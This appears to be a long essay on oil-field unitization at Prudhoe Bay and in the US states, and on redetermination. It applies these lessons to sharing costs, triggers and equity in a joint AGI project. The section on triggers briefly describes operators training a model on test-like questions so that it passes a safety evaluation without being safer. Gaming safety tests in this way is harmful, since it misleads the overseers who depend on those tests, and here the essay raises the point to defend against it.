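In February 1995 the pipeline's operator relaxed its limit on the natural gas liquids it would carry. ARCO, which ran the gas plant, increased production of the liquids. BP, which ran the station that blended them into the crude, refused to blend the extra amount. When ARCO tried to blend some at an earlier point, BP cut its own blending to offset this. BP also went to court for the right to take its share of the oil separately, and asked for permission to build another pipeline inside the field. The field didn't need another pipeline, and BP wanted it only to keep its oil away from ARCO's liquids.

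Each company told the regulator that only its own approach would prevent waste. BP estimated that injecting as much as possible would recover an extra 150 to 200 million barrels, and that ARCO's plan would lose 60 to 80 million of those. The regulator sided with ARCO, at least for the short term, and BP complied, so it isn't clear that BP's plan was better for the field. Both companies were experienced operators who knew the reservoir well, but they gave opposite technical advice, and each company's advice matched its shares. A unit with equal shares could have largely trusted its operator's advice.

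The regulator concluded that the dispute would probably not have arisen if the owners had combined their oil and gas interests, and began planning to force them to. None of the large owners wanted this. In July 1996 the Alaska Department of Law advised that the regulator had no power to rewrite the shares, because the state had already approved the owners' voluntary agreement, and the regulator backed down. One of its commissioners, Tuckerman Babcock, later said that the threat alone had pushed the owners towards a deal, but the deal came years later, after a merger had changed who the owners were.

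Smith suggested that the owners had put up with the arrangement for so long because they preferred a series of smaller disputes to one negotiation in which they risked their entire stake. There may also have been no deal that would have suited them all. Smith and Libecap (2001) argue in *Regulatory Remedies to the Common Pool* that when a field contains two different substances, every plan for a single unit may leave at least one owner worse off than under some other arrangement. A regulator that forced such owners to combine their interests would harm at least one of them.

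### The merger of 2000

BP offered $27 billion for ARCO in 1999. The Federal Trade Commission would approve the purchase only if ARCO's Alaskan business went to Phillips Petroleum. ExxonMobil then sued to block that sale. It claimed a right of first refusal under a 1964 agreement (*BP Amoco, ExxonMobil, Phillips realign Alaska interests*, Oil & Gas Journal), and it was worried about Phillips operating half the field (Nelson 2000, *FTC Signs Off*).

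The settlement finally gave each large owner the same percentage share of the oil as of the gas. Nelson's *Prudhoe ownership aligned; BP named operator* lists the shares as 36.8 percent for ExxonMobil, 36.5 percent for Phillips and 26.7 percent for BP. BP became the only operator that July. It gave up about 390 million barrels of its proven oil reserves at the field in exchange for gas and the operatorship. Petroleum News reported an estimate that having one operator would save the owners $100 million a year.

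Under the new shares, the plan that gains $60 million of oil and loses $100 million of gas would cost BP $10.7 million, Phillips $14.6 million and ExxonMobil $14.7 million, so none of them would propose it.

The smaller owners had to agree separately. ChevronTexaco held out until September 2002, when it got a better share than the larger companies had first offered, according to *Open to the public?* (Nelson 2002). It ended up with 1.16 percent. The owners then swapped parts of their leases until each company's percentage was the same in every lease in the unit.

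BP's later behaviour fits the equal-share rule. In 2012 the regulator asked whether the field was selling gas liquids that it should be injecting. BP replied that all the owners wanted to keep selling as much as possible (Nelson 2013, *Revisiting 1995 decision*), although it had fought that policy in 1995. This is only suggestive, because the field was 17 years older and the 1995 order still required BP to sell the liquids.

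### Partners who want different things from AI

Forethought's draft treaty for an international AGI project formally satisfies the equal-share rule, but the project's members would want more than profits. The American government would probably value military uses highly. Companies would want products to sell, countries that make chips or chipmaking equipment would want large orders, and some members might care mostly about avoiding a catastrophe. They would be in much the same position as the oil and gas owners at Prudhoe Bay, with compute in place of the gas plant, because the operator can't use the same chips for two things at once.

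Suppose a chipmaking country holds 2 percent of the equity, and the project could buy another $10 billion of chips for a training run that would bring in only $6 billion. The country would bear $80 million of the $4 billion loss. If its own companies made a profit of $1 billion on the chips, it would still vote for the purchase. These numbers are invented, but any member that also sells to the project has this conflict.

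One common share could solve this problem if it covered the chip profits too. The chipmakers could sell to the project at cost or pay their profits into the common pool, much as the Prudhoe Bay owners swapped parts of their leases. The country would presumably want more equity in return, so the members would have to agree on what its chips were worth.

Military use is harder to share. The project couldn't give the Netherlands 2 percent of an American military advantage, and some members might not want a share anyway. It could instead charge for military use and divide the money by equity, so the United States, with 52 percent, would get back 52 cents of every dollar it paid. But the members would still have to agree on a price, and the United States would want a low one while the others wanted a high one. There would be no open market to set the price, just as there was none for Alaska's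 gas without a pipeline.

The members could instead create separate military and commercial programmes, each with its own shares. That agreement would be easier to sign, but it would repeat the mistake of 1977, since two groups of owners would compete for the same compute. They could also exclude military work from the project, but a general-purpose model is likely to have both military and commercial capabilities.

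Whether partners agree also depends on the form their returns take. Oil companies can take their shares in barrels because each can sell a barrel for about the same price. If members of an AI project each received a copy of the model, a country with a large software industry or a large army could do much more with it than a small country could. Members would then want the operator to build different models, even if they split the costs fairly. Paying them in cash would align their interests better, but unlike oil companies, they would lose the freedom to compete as sellers.

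Equal shares wouldn't settle disagreements about safety either. Suppose two members each own half of a project, and a one-year delay would cost it $50 billion. One member thinks the delay would cut the risk of a $1 trillion accident by 10 percentage points, which makes it worth $100 billion. The other thinks it would cut the risk by 1 point, which makes it worth $10 billion. The first expects to gain $25 billion from the delay, and the second expects to lose $20 billion. These figures count only the members' own losses, not harm to people outside the project. Oil owners can drill a test well when they disagree about what is underground, but an AI project can't wait for an accident to find out who was right.

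Equal shares would still help a little in this case. Neither member would profit from exaggerating its view of the risk, so good evidence would be more likely to persuade either one. At Prudhoe Bay, by contrast, BP and ARCO had opposing financial interests in the answer.

A common share could probably align the members on commercial sales and, with some effort, on chip purchases. I doubt it could align them on military use. If Smith and Libecap's argument applies here, a treaty that required one share to cover every interest could leave some member worse off than if it stayed out, and that member might refuse to join.

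### Triggers for an AI project

An AI project could also have phases. It might begin with closed research, then use its models to speed up its own work, and later release them commercially. Members that mainly want revenue would push for an earlier release than members that worry about accidents. They could agree in advance on what has to happen before each new phase begins.

MAGIC sets a condition of this kind by requiring a safety proof before any more capable model. An operator would struggle to fake a proof, but researchers might never find one. Members waiting for profits would soon want an easier condition.

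Training compute, like the ratio of gas to oil, would be simple to measure, more so than any other trigger. But it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a fixed limit would allow increasingly capable models. Forethought would let its project change the limit, which addresses this problem, but the members could fight over each change.

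Tests of what a model can do are closer to what the members care about, but an operator can manipulate them more easily. If a model had to pass a safety test before release, an operator in a hurry could train it on similar questions so that it passed sooner without being any safer. In an oil field, a company that holds back production to bring on the secondary phase sooner only delays it, and it is hard to think of an AI test where manipulation would backfire in this way. The project could make cheating harder by having outside testers choose the questions after training ends.

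Members of an AI project would also have more reason to cheat than most oil companies do. A member that sells AI products might earn almost nothing from the research phase and a great deal after release, a much bigger difference than the roughly one percentage point between phases in the multi-phase oil units. The project could narrow the gap by giving each member the same percentage in every phase, but members with businesses outside the project would still care about the release date.

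The members should therefore agree on their triggers at the start, before they know who will benefit most from an early release. The project should also stay in its current phase by default until somebody shows that the conditions for the next phase have been met. A rule that let the project continue until a danger appeared would be harder to enforce, because the members would have to stop just when they expected to start making money.

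## How do oil companies agree on what each lease is worth?

Holding shares in the same venture keeps partners aligned whatever the size of each share, but each partner would still like a bigger one. In an oil unit, the owners argue over the formula that converts their different pieces of underground rock into percentages of the unit. In *Unitization Formulas Need Scrutiny*, Cline and Stanley (1993) call the formula the hardest thing for the owners to settle.

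### Building a participation formula

The owners first choose what to measure. Acreage is the simplest option, but they can also use the oil in place, the reserves that wells can still recover, or current output. Cline and Stanley list 14 common measures, including the pressure at the bottom of the wells and the present value of future production.

Next, engineers work out each lease's percentage of the field's total on every measure. The owners then weight the measures and add up the results, as in the New Mexico unit.

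Suppose a field has two leases. The owner of lease A has drilled many wells and is draining its oil quickly. Lease B has thicker rock but only a few wells.

| Measure | Lease A | Lease B | A's percentage | B's percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acreage | 600 acres | 400 acres | 60 | 40 |
| Oil in place | 40 million barrels | 60 million barrels | 40 | 60 |
| Remaining reserves | 6 million barrels | 14 million barrels | 30 | 70 |
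| Current output | 1,400 barrels a day | 600 barrels a day | 70 | 30 |

A's owner proposes a formula that puts half the weight on current output, 20 percent each on oil in place and remaining reserves, and 10 percent on acreage:

A's share = 0.10 × 60 + 0.20 × 40 + 0.20 × 30 + 0.50 × 70 = 55 percent

B's owner wants 40 percent each on oil in place and remaining reserves, and 10 percent each on acreage and current output:

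A's share = 0.10 × 60 + 0.40 × 40 + 0.40 × 30 + 0.10 × 70 = 41 percent

The two sides agree on every number in the table, but A holds the majority under one formula and B under the other. If the unit earns $200 million, the choice of weights moves $28 million between them. It also determines which side can outvote the other if the unit decides by simple majority.

Both formulas are defensible. Anyone can check current output, but it depends partly on how many wells A's owner chose to drill. Oil in place is closer to what each lease contributes over the life of the unit, but engineers can only estimate it. In practice, according to Cline and Stanley, owners with old wells favour formulas based on past production, while those with newer wells prefer current output and estimates of what their wells will eventually produce. A common compromise is to use one formula early in the unit's life and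 another later.

State regulators seldom decide what each lease is worth. They generally ask only whether the formula for dividing revenue is reasonable. Stricter scrutiny could lead to endless arguments, because competent engineers disagree about which formula is best. Cline and Stanley compared five formulas that a state had recently approved for small water-injection projects. The fields had similar rock, size, depth and stage of depletion, but the formulas varied widely and would have given the same owner quite different revenues.

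In Canada, Alberta Energy's *Guide for Unit Agreements* (2018) encourages owners to combine two or three measures, such as the volume of oil-bearing pores in the rock, remaining reserves and productivity. The province normally rejects formulas that rely mainly on surface area or heavily penalize undrilled land.

Small owners are at a disadvantage in these talks. A large company has engineers who do this work routinely, but a study of its own may cost a small company more than it could gain. Cline and Stanley warn that operators often leave the engineering report out of the papers they send to other owners, and that many plans list each owner's percentage without the formula behind it. Some formulas seem aimed more at the operator's revenue than at fairness. Contesting a formula is also risky, because the longer the talks continue, the more likely they are to collapse.

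### Why talks stall

Unlike the owners in the two-lease example, real owners often don't accept the same measurements, because a well provides data only about the rock close to it. Engineers have to estimate everything between the wells, and their estimates depend on the mathematical method they use. On the Prentice field in West Texas, companies disagreed by 60 to 100 percent about porosity, the fraction of the rock that is pores and can therefore hold oil. Libecap and Wiggins found that such disagreements helped delay a unit there for nine years.

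A disagreement of that size can change a lease's share substantially. Suppose leases A and B contain equal volumes of rock, and everyone agrees that B has a porosity of 10 percent. One engineer thinks A's porosity is also 10 percent, and another thinks it is 20 percent. If the leases are otherwise alike, the first engineer would give A half of the oil in place and the second would give it two thirds. Porosity is one of the easier properties to estimate, since it stays roughly the same. Remaining reserves are harder to estimate because they depend on how oil and gas will move through the rock over many years.

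Companies also know things about their own leases that others can't easily verify. A well may produce little because the rock is poor or because its owner has been running it slowly, and only the owner's records show which. The owner could share those records, but the other companies would have reason to suspect it of sharing them selectively.

An owner who privately believes that its lease is worth less than the public data suggest has every reason to sign quickly. One who believes that its lease is worth more may prefer to wait until further production proves it right. Waiting damages the reservoir, but the owner bears only part of that damage. If a unit formed today would be worth V, and delay would reduce this by L while raising the owner's share from s to s + d, the owner compares:

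joining now: s × V

waiting: (s + d) × (V − L)

In a hypothetical example, a unit is worth $100 million today and $90 million after a delay, and waiting would add 2 percentage points to an owner's share. An owner with 5 percent would get $5 million now or $6.3 million later, so it would wait. An owner with 40 percent would get $40 million now or $37.8 million later, so it would sign. The example shows why Libecap and Wiggins expect resistance mainly from small companies with very productive leases. A large company usually holds several leases in a field, so it may lose on one and gain on another, and it also bears more of the loss from delay.

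The best leases are the hardest to value, because they will produce the longest and more can change in the meantime. If the other owners pay a company that holds out by claiming its lease is better than it looks, every other company has a reason to make the same claim. Disputes shrink as a field empties, because there is less oil left to disagree about and more production data to go on. Companies therefore tend to form units late, when much of the benefit is already lost.

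The two economists read the unitization files of one of the largest producers in Texas. Detailed company records on seven Texas fields showed that none had ended up with a complete unit. In a companion article, *Oil field unitization*, Wiggins and Libecap (1985) attributed the failure of such talks mainly to unequal information about what the leases were worth. The files are unusually direct evidence because they record what companies said during the talks. But small rivals may get more of the blame in a large producer's files than they would in their own.

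Some owners had reason to refuse to join a unit even if they knew exactly what every lease was worth. For decades, Texas regulators exempted small leases from the rules on spacing wells and let them produce more per acre than large ones. By 1933, small companies on the East Texas field had drilled one well per 9 acres, while the 24 largest companies had drilled one per 14 acres. A small company would lose the benefit of its extra wells in a unit that divided the oil by acreage.

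Others may have doubted that the unit would be run well. In *Competition and Unitization in Oil Extraction*, Mohan and Goorha (2011) argue that unitization isn't always better than competitive drilling, because no contract can cover everything that might happen in a field. A unit can become an anticommons, in which several owners can each block a decision and the resource goes underused. The quarrels at Prudhoe Bay make this plausible, though the owners there faced the special problem of separate oil and gas shares.

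A laboratory experiment can help separate these explanations, because the experimenter decides what each bargainer knows. In *Imperfect Information, Multilateral Bargaining, and Unitization*, Wiggins, Hackett and Battalio (1991) had people bargain with imperfect information under conditions based on oil-field talks. They concluded that imperfect information affects both which sharing rule people choose and whether they reach a deal. They used their results, which were consistent with earlier bargaining experiments by the economist Alvin Roth and his colleagues, to reinterpret the evidence from real fields. This supports the view that unequal information can prevent a deal, but the experiment can't show how many Texas units failed for that reason and how many failed because small companies wanted to keep their extra wells.

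### Agreeing before anyone finds oil

If private information causes much of the trouble, companies should find it easier to agree before they have any. The US government encourages early agreement on federal land. Companies that identify a promising rock formation usually combine the leases above it within six months, before drilling has shown where the oil is. They share exploration costs in proportion to acreage.

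When a well finds oil, the Bureau of Land Management, which supervises the leases, draws a participating area around the proven land. Companies divide the returns according to how many acres they hold inside that area, and they receive nothing for land outside it until someone finds commercial quantities of oil there too. Suppose companies A, B and C each contribute 1,000 acres. The first discovery proves 600 acres of A's land and 200 acres of B's, so A gets 75 percent of that area's returns, B gets 25 percent and C gets nothing. If a later well proves 200 acres of C's land and the bureau adds them to the area, the shares become 60, 20 and 20 percent.

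When they sign, the companies only have to accept the rule, not predict any of these percentages, and none of them knows yet whether it will gain or lose under that rule. The participating area also protects the owner of a rich lease from sharing its oil with the owners of barren land. A company that thinks the operator is neglecting its lease can drill there at its own expense. If it finds recoverable oil, it can demand to join the participating area and recover a multiple of its drilling costs.

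The government adds two incentives. An ordinary federal lease lasts up to 20 years, but a lease in a unit lasts as long as the unit does. Unitized land also doesn't count towards the 246,080 acres that one company may lease in a state. The government has a direct interest in efficient production because it owns the land and collects royalties.

Acreage is a crude measure, and not everyone would agree to use it. The Alabama Oil and Gas Board's *OGR 20 Chapter on Fieldwide Unitization* explains that the best allocation isn't possible when a field is new, because too little is known about the reservoir, and that a later unit can correct earlier inequities. This is a good argument for waiting if the owners eventually reach a deal. But a precise formula is no use if they never sign it, and in the meantime they may drill unnecessary wells and lose pressure. An acreage rule can also be fair when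 the owners agree to it, even if its results look unfair afterwards. If two companies hold equal acreage and neither knows which half is richer, an equal split gives both what they could reasonably expect.

Libecap and Wiggins tested how much timing matters by comparing Wyoming, where most land is federal, with Oklahoma and Texas, where most oil land is private. They calculated how much of each state's oil came from fieldwide units between 1948 and 1975.

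| | Wyoming | Oklahoma | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| When companies could form a unit | Before discovery, on federal land | After developing the field | After developing the field |
| Consent needed | A majority, on federal land | 63 percent by acreage from 1951 | Everyone |
| Fieldwide units' share of output, 1948 | 58% | 9% | 0% |
| 1955 | 55% | 25% | 4% |
| 1965 | 70% | 30% | 16% |
| 1975 | 82% | 38% | 20% |

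The early Texas figures make bargaining look harder than it was, because the state's antitrust laws effectively banned units until 1949. The later Texas figures leave out partial units, which were common in the state. In 1971 the 15 largest partial units produced 26 percent of Texas's oil, more than all its fieldwide units combined. The Oklahoma figures may be too low in some years, because units didn't always have the same names as their fields and the economists couldn't always match them.

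Older and smaller fields should be easier to unitize, so the economists also ran a regression, a statistical method for estimating the effect of one factor while holding others constant. In simplified form, it was:

percentage of output from fieldwide units = a + b × depletion + c × average field size + effects of the state's rules

Depletion was the fraction of a state's known recoverable oil that companies had already produced. The model used 84 observations, one per state per year. Texas was the baseline, and Wyoming and Oklahoma could each have a different starting level and different effects of depletion and field size.

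After these adjustments, the share of output from fieldwide units in 1975 was about 59 percentage points higher in Wyoming than in Texas (with a margin of error of about 7 points) and about 14 points higher in Oklahoma than in Texas (with a margin of about 8). At the average values for the whole period, the differences were 58 points for Wyoming and 37 for Oklahoma. Depletion mattered more in Oklahoma, where an extra 10 points of depletion was associated with about 16 more points of unitized output, compared with 6 in Texas. The economists had expected this, because in Oklahoma the owners of only 63 percent of a field had to reach the stage of depletion at which they would agree.

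The voting rules differed too, so the Wyoming result can't be attributed to timing alone. Oklahoma helps separate the effects of timing and voting rules, because companies there formed units as late as those in Texas, but a majority could force the rest to join. In a random sample of 261 Oklahoma fields, 134 had between 67 and 99 percent support. Many of those fields would probably have had no complete unit under the Texas rule.

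Subtracting Oklahoma's estimated difference from Wyoming's roughly shows how much the voting rule leaves unexplained, about 45 points in 1975 and 21 points using averages for the whole period. That remainder includes the effects of everything else that set Wyoming apart, such as the government's incentives and its interest as landowner. Federal leases were also much larger. A company could lease up to 2,560 acres for prospecting, while on the Oklahoma City field in 1930 about 85 leases covered less than 50 acres each. Fewer and larger leases should make any agreement easier. The regression can't separate these causes because only one of the three states had early units.

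Land ownership may also help explain why the laws differed. Libecap and Wiggins argue that small companies had more political influence in Texas than in Oklahoma and used it to block compulsory units. *Land Tenure Patterns and Unitization* accepts this in part but argues that land ownership patterns also matter. If so, some of the gap between Texas and Oklahoma may reflect the conditions that produced their laws as well as the laws themselves.

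Comparing older and newer federal fields gives better evidence about timing than the regression does, because it holds more of the other conditions constant. Companies in both had the same landlord and could get the same exemption from the acreage limit, but those in the older fields began negotiating after they had developed the field. Libecap and Wiggins found that those talks dragged on and often broke down, much as talks did in Texas and Oklahoma. For example, companies discovered Salt Creek, Wyoming's largest field, in 1917 but didn't unitize it until 1939. Bargaining can't explain all of that delay, because Congress didn't add unitization to the federal leasing law until 1930.

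### Recalculating the shares later

Owners could also start with rough shares and correct them as they learn more, but Libecap and Wiggins found that units in the three states didn't do this. Once the operator has rearranged the wells, nobody can tell which lease a barrel came from, or which lease would have produced it without the unit. So the owners had to fix the shares permanently when they signed, which gave them more reason to fight over every percentage point. Federal exploratory units were a partial exception. Their participating areas could grow or shrink, but the shares within each area still followed acreage.

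Many offshore units recalculate their shares, in a process called redetermination. Engineers can do this because they usually base the shares on an estimate of the oil and gas originally in place, not on what each lease has produced. New wells and surveys can improve that estimate even after the oil has moved. GEO ExPro lists several common triggers, including a major drilling programme, a set time after production starts, or the recovery of a set amount of the expected oil.

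Modern practice developed mainly in the North Sea in the 1970s and 1980s. Outside the United States, the state usually owns the oil and leases out large areas, so fewer reservoirs used to cross from one company's area into another's. Such cases became more common as governments offered smaller blocks and more companies entered the market, according to Weaver and Asmus in *Unitizing Oil and Gas Fields Around the World*. A government can lose oil to drainage when a reservoir crosses a national border, but not when it crosses a boundary between two companies' areas and the government owns the oil on both sides. Mauritania and Senegal agreed in 2018 to develop one cross-border field, Greater Tortue/Ahmeyim, with an initial equal split and a procedure for later redeterminations.

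With a redetermination clause, a company that believes its side of the field is richer doesn't have to hold out for a bigger share before signing. It can join now and make its case when the evidence arrives. The disadvantage is that the owners have to argue about the shares again, which doesn't produce any more oil. A company may have a team spend many months or even years preparing its case, and also pay for an outside expert and perhaps lawyers. In a large field, 1 percent of the shares can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so each side has good reason to spend heavily to win it from the other.

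Companies often agree in the contract to refer the dispute to an independent expert. Under the pendulum method, which an association of international petroleum negotiators promotes, the expert makes an estimate and then must choose the company's proposal closest to it. Suppose A claims 60 percent of the field, and B says A should have 45. If the expert's estimate is 54, A's claim is 6 points away and B's is 9, so A gets 60 percent. If A had claimed 65 percent, its claim would have been 11 points away, and A would have received 45. A company that exaggerates therefore risks losing to a more moderate rival. The method works best with two parties, because having more leaves room to manipulate the outcome.

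A larger share can lose a company money. Most contracts require a company whose share rises to pay a larger part of past costs, usually over a much shorter period than the field has left to run. At the first redetermination of the Balmoral field in the British North Sea, the company whose share rose went to court because it didn't want the increase. Development had been expensive and oil prices were low, so the larger share cost it a considerable amount of money.

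In an invented example, the partners have spent $1 billion on a field, and one company's share rises from 40 to 45 percent. The company owes the others $50 million for past spending. If the remaining oil will earn only $600 million after operating costs, the extra 5 percent is worth $30 million, so the increase leaves the company $20 million worse off. It then has reason to argue that its own side of the field is poorer than it really is. Whether owners overstate or understate their side of the field can therefore depend on the oil price.

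Many owners have decided that redetermination isn't worth the trouble. In 2006, Weaver and Asmus noted a trend away from it. As new North Sea fields became smaller, a correction to the shares was less likely to cover the cost of working it out. The companies at the Armada gas fields, which had many owners and a complicated structure, agreed on fixed shares in 1994. The agreement for Peik, a field that crosses the border between Britain and Norway, allows the shares to change only if all the parties consent. Since any gain for one party is a loss for another, the original shares are likely to last.

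## How could each party's contribution to an AI project be valued?

Oil companies argue over how much each lease is worth, but every lease contributes oil. The partners in a joint AI project would contribute chips, cash, trained models, know-how and political permission, which have no common measure of value. Some of these contributions would also lose much of their value if the owner let the other partners examine them closely.

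### What the partners would bring

| Contribution | Possible measure | Could an outsider measure it without learning the secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Chips of each type, or gigawatts of data-centre power | Yes, by inspecting sites and contracts |
| Model weights | Test scores | Mostly, because testers can question a model without seeing its weights |
| Unpublished methods | Compute saved in training | Only indirectly, through a trial |
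| Staff | Headcount, pay, past results | Headcount yes, ability hardly |
| Data | Size, licences, effect on a trained model | Size yes, usefulness only by training on it |
| Money | Dollars | Yes |
| Chip supply | Chips or chipmaking machines delivered | Yes, but not how well the project would do without them |
| Energy | Megawatts connected to the site | Yes |
| Market access | What customers there already spend | Spending yes, but not how long a government will keep its promise |

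Compute is fairly easy to measure, but developers don't publish much about it. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. The company uses four families of chips, but its filing doesn't give the split between them or the total in gigawatts. An inspector could supply both figures without learning anything about the models run on the chips.

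Testers can measure what a model does without seeing its weights, but the developer has to give them access to its best unreleased model. Weights also go out of date, unlike oil in the ground. Anthropic claims that Opus 5.5 costs about 40 percent less per task than Opus 5, so a price agreed for Opus 5 would soon have been too high.

Unpublished methods are the hardest to value. Buyers can't tell what a secret is worth until they know it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962. One way around it would be a trial in which neutral testers give each developer the same data and compare how much compute each needs to reach a given score. If company A needs 100 units and company B needs 150, A's methods would save B a third of its compute. On a training run that would cost B $3 billion, that saving is worth $1 billion. But a method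 that works in a small trial may fail in a large training run, and the largest runs are too expensive to repeat for a valuation.

Counting staff is simple but not very informative, since a few researchers may matter more than hundreds of their colleagues, and any of them can quit. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives Anthropic's headcount as about 5,300 at the end of September. That month, the company's own model, Claude, wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its codebase. Some of the work that seems to come from talented staff is therefore produced with the model weights, and a formula that counted both staff and weights in full would credit Anthropic twice for the same work.

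### Three formulas for two companies

The partners could use a measure of each company as a whole, such as its revenue or market valuation, instead of valuing each item. They could also use compute as a stand-in for everything else. OpenAI and Anthropic have published or leaked enough figures to try all three formulas on a hypothetical project with only those two partners.

Most press reports about revenue give a run rate, which companies often calculate by multiplying one month's revenue by 12. Anthropic's run rate passed $65 billion in July 2026, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate is $20 billion lower than reported*. Press reports put OpenAI's at $40 billion in August and at $70 billion in late September, less than seven weeks later. OpenAI's share of a joint project would have been:

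with the August figure: 40 / (40 + 65) = 38 percent

with the September figure: 70 / (70 + 65) = 52 percent

Much of the jump came from a change in accounting, although OpenAI had also grown in the meantime. Mills (2026) explained on 8 October, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, that OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion by its own method. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate it by Anthropic's method for investors who wanted to compare the two companies. If a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own part of certain partner sales. If the provider keeps $20, two companies with identical sales could therefore report $100 and $80, and a revenue formula would split the project between them 56 to 44.

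Anthropic's run rate was $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion a month later, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. OpenAI's share of the two companies' combined run rate for September is 41 percent if each company uses its own method and 50 percent if both use Anthropic's. The 50 percent figure is rough because investors lacked the information for an accurate conversion, according to a Bloomberg report cited by 董 (2026) in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*. OpenAI's run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026). Combined with Anthropic's October figure, that gives OpenAI a 38 percent share.

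All of these run rates are unaudited. Revenue over a full quarter is a better basis because it doesn't assume that one good month will continue. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter. OpenAI's was about $10 billion, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which would give it 37 percent of the two companies' combined revenue.

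The partners could settle the accounting by hiring one auditor to apply one method to both companies, but they would still have to choose a valuation date. In 2025 OpenAI earned nearly $3 for every dollar that Anthropic did, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026), so the same formula would have given OpenAI almost 75 percent. Anthropic then narrowed the gap, so within nine months those terms would have favored OpenAI at Anthropic's expense.

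Market valuations should in principle capture everything investors know about a company, including its staff and its prospects. OpenAI's November funding round reportedly valued it at $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Anthropic went public that month at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion including employees' stock options (Gulf News, *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*). If the two companies' shares in a joint project were proportional to these valuations, OpenAI's would be 45 percent.

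This number is unstable too. Anthropic's shares fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November and reached $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. If the $1.5 trillion had moved in line with the share price, OpenAI's share would have dropped from 48 to 36 percent in eight days, with no change in OpenAI's own valuation, which changes only when it raises money. The partners could average Anthropic's price over several months, but those months would have to come before anyone heard about the project, because afterwards the price would partly depend on how large a share investors expected Anthropic to get.

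A formula based on compute would favour OpenAI, which told investors in April that it planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030. In September, *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI* relayed an analysis by The Information that found Anthropic had signed contracts for at least 14.8 gigawatts since October 2025, on top of the 1 or 2 it already had. In a split between the two companies, OpenAI would get about 65 percent. However, this compares a plan with signed contracts, and neither figure is a count of chips already running. A formula based on spending would give a similar result. OpenAI expected to spend about $750 billion on compute by 2030, and Anthropic has committed to about $452 billion by the end of that year.

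| Formula | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run rate, September, each company's own method | $50 billion | $71 billion | 41% |
| Run rate, September, Anthropic's method | About $70 billion | $71 billion | 50% |
| Third-quarter revenue, own methods | About $10 billion | $17 billion | 37% |
| Valuation, November | $1.25 trillion | $1.5 trillion | 45% |
| Compute capacity, planned or contracted | 30 gigawatts | About 16 gigawatts | 65% |
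| Compute spending to 2030, expected or committed | $750 billion | $452 billion | 62% |

If the project made $200 billion in profit, the choice between dividing it by quarterly revenue and dividing it by compute capacity would move $56 billion from one company to the other. Like the owners of old and new wells, each company would have a reasonable argument for the formula that favored it. Anthropic could say that customers have already judged the two companies' products, and OpenAI could reply that training the next model takes chips. Weighting revenue, valuation and capacity equally would give OpenAI 49 percent. The two companies might well accept that split, mainly because it is close to half.

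Companies could also manipulate each formula if they knew it in advance. A company could raise its revenue by selling at a loss, or sign contracts for compute it doesn't need and cancel them after its contribution was measured. Anthropic's deal to rent servers from SpaceX, for example, lets either side cancel with 90 days' notice. Measuring contributions as of a past date would prevent most of this.

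Google DeepMind's contribution would be harder to value, because it belongs to a larger company and has no share price of its own. A government that supplied land, electricity and legal permission would score zero on revenue and valuation, even though the project might be impossible without it.

### What could each party do alone?

Another approach is to ask how much each partner adds to what the others could do without it. The answer depends on who has already joined. A chip supplier adds nothing to a project without a developer, for example, but a lot to one that has a developer and no chips. The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, deals with this by averaging a party's added value over all the orders in which the parties could join:

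party's value = average over all orders of (value of the group with the party − value of the group just before it joined)

The values always add up to the value of the whole project. Two parties that add the same amount to every group get the same share, and a party that never adds anything gets nothing.

In an invented case, a leading developer is worth 60 alone, 90 with a chip supplier, 80 with a funder and 120 with both. The supplier and the funder are worth nothing without the developer. Three parties can join in six orders:

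| Order of joining | Developer adds | Supplier adds | Funder adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, supplier, funder | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Developer, funder, supplier | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Supplier, developer, funder | 90 | 0 | 30 |
| Supplier, funder, developer | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Funder, developer, supplier | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| Funder, supplier, developer | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 88.3 | 18.3 | 13.3 |
| Share of the project | 74% | 15% | 11% |

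Now suppose the developer insists that it would do nearly as well on its own. It estimates a value of 100 if it works alone, 110 with the supplier, 105 with the funder and 120 with both. The shares become 91 percent for the developer, 6 percent for the supplier and 3 percent for the funder. The complete project is still worth 120, and the partners would contribute the same things to it. The parties disagree only about what would happen without a deal, and nobody can observe that if they make one.

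The supplier, in turn, can argue for a larger share. If it could credibly threaten to cut off the developer's chips, the developer might be worth only 20 alone and 40 with the funder, but still 90 with the supplier and 120 with both. The supplier's share would then rise from 15 to 32 percent, the developer's would fall from 74 to 57 percent, and the funder's would stay at 11 percent.

Two rival AI developers have a similar problem. Suppose a joint project is worth 120 to them, while the winner of a race would get 100 and the loser nothing. If they agree that A has a 55 percent chance of winning, A expects 55 from racing and B expects 45. The Shapley value splits the extra 20 equally, so A gets 65 and B gets 55. But if A thinks its chance is 70 percent and B thinks its own is 60 percent, together they expect 130 from racing. No division of 120 can give both of them what they expect, even though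 at least one of them must be wrong. Oil owners eventually learn what their leases are worth from further production, but AI developers might learn who was ahead only when one of them won.

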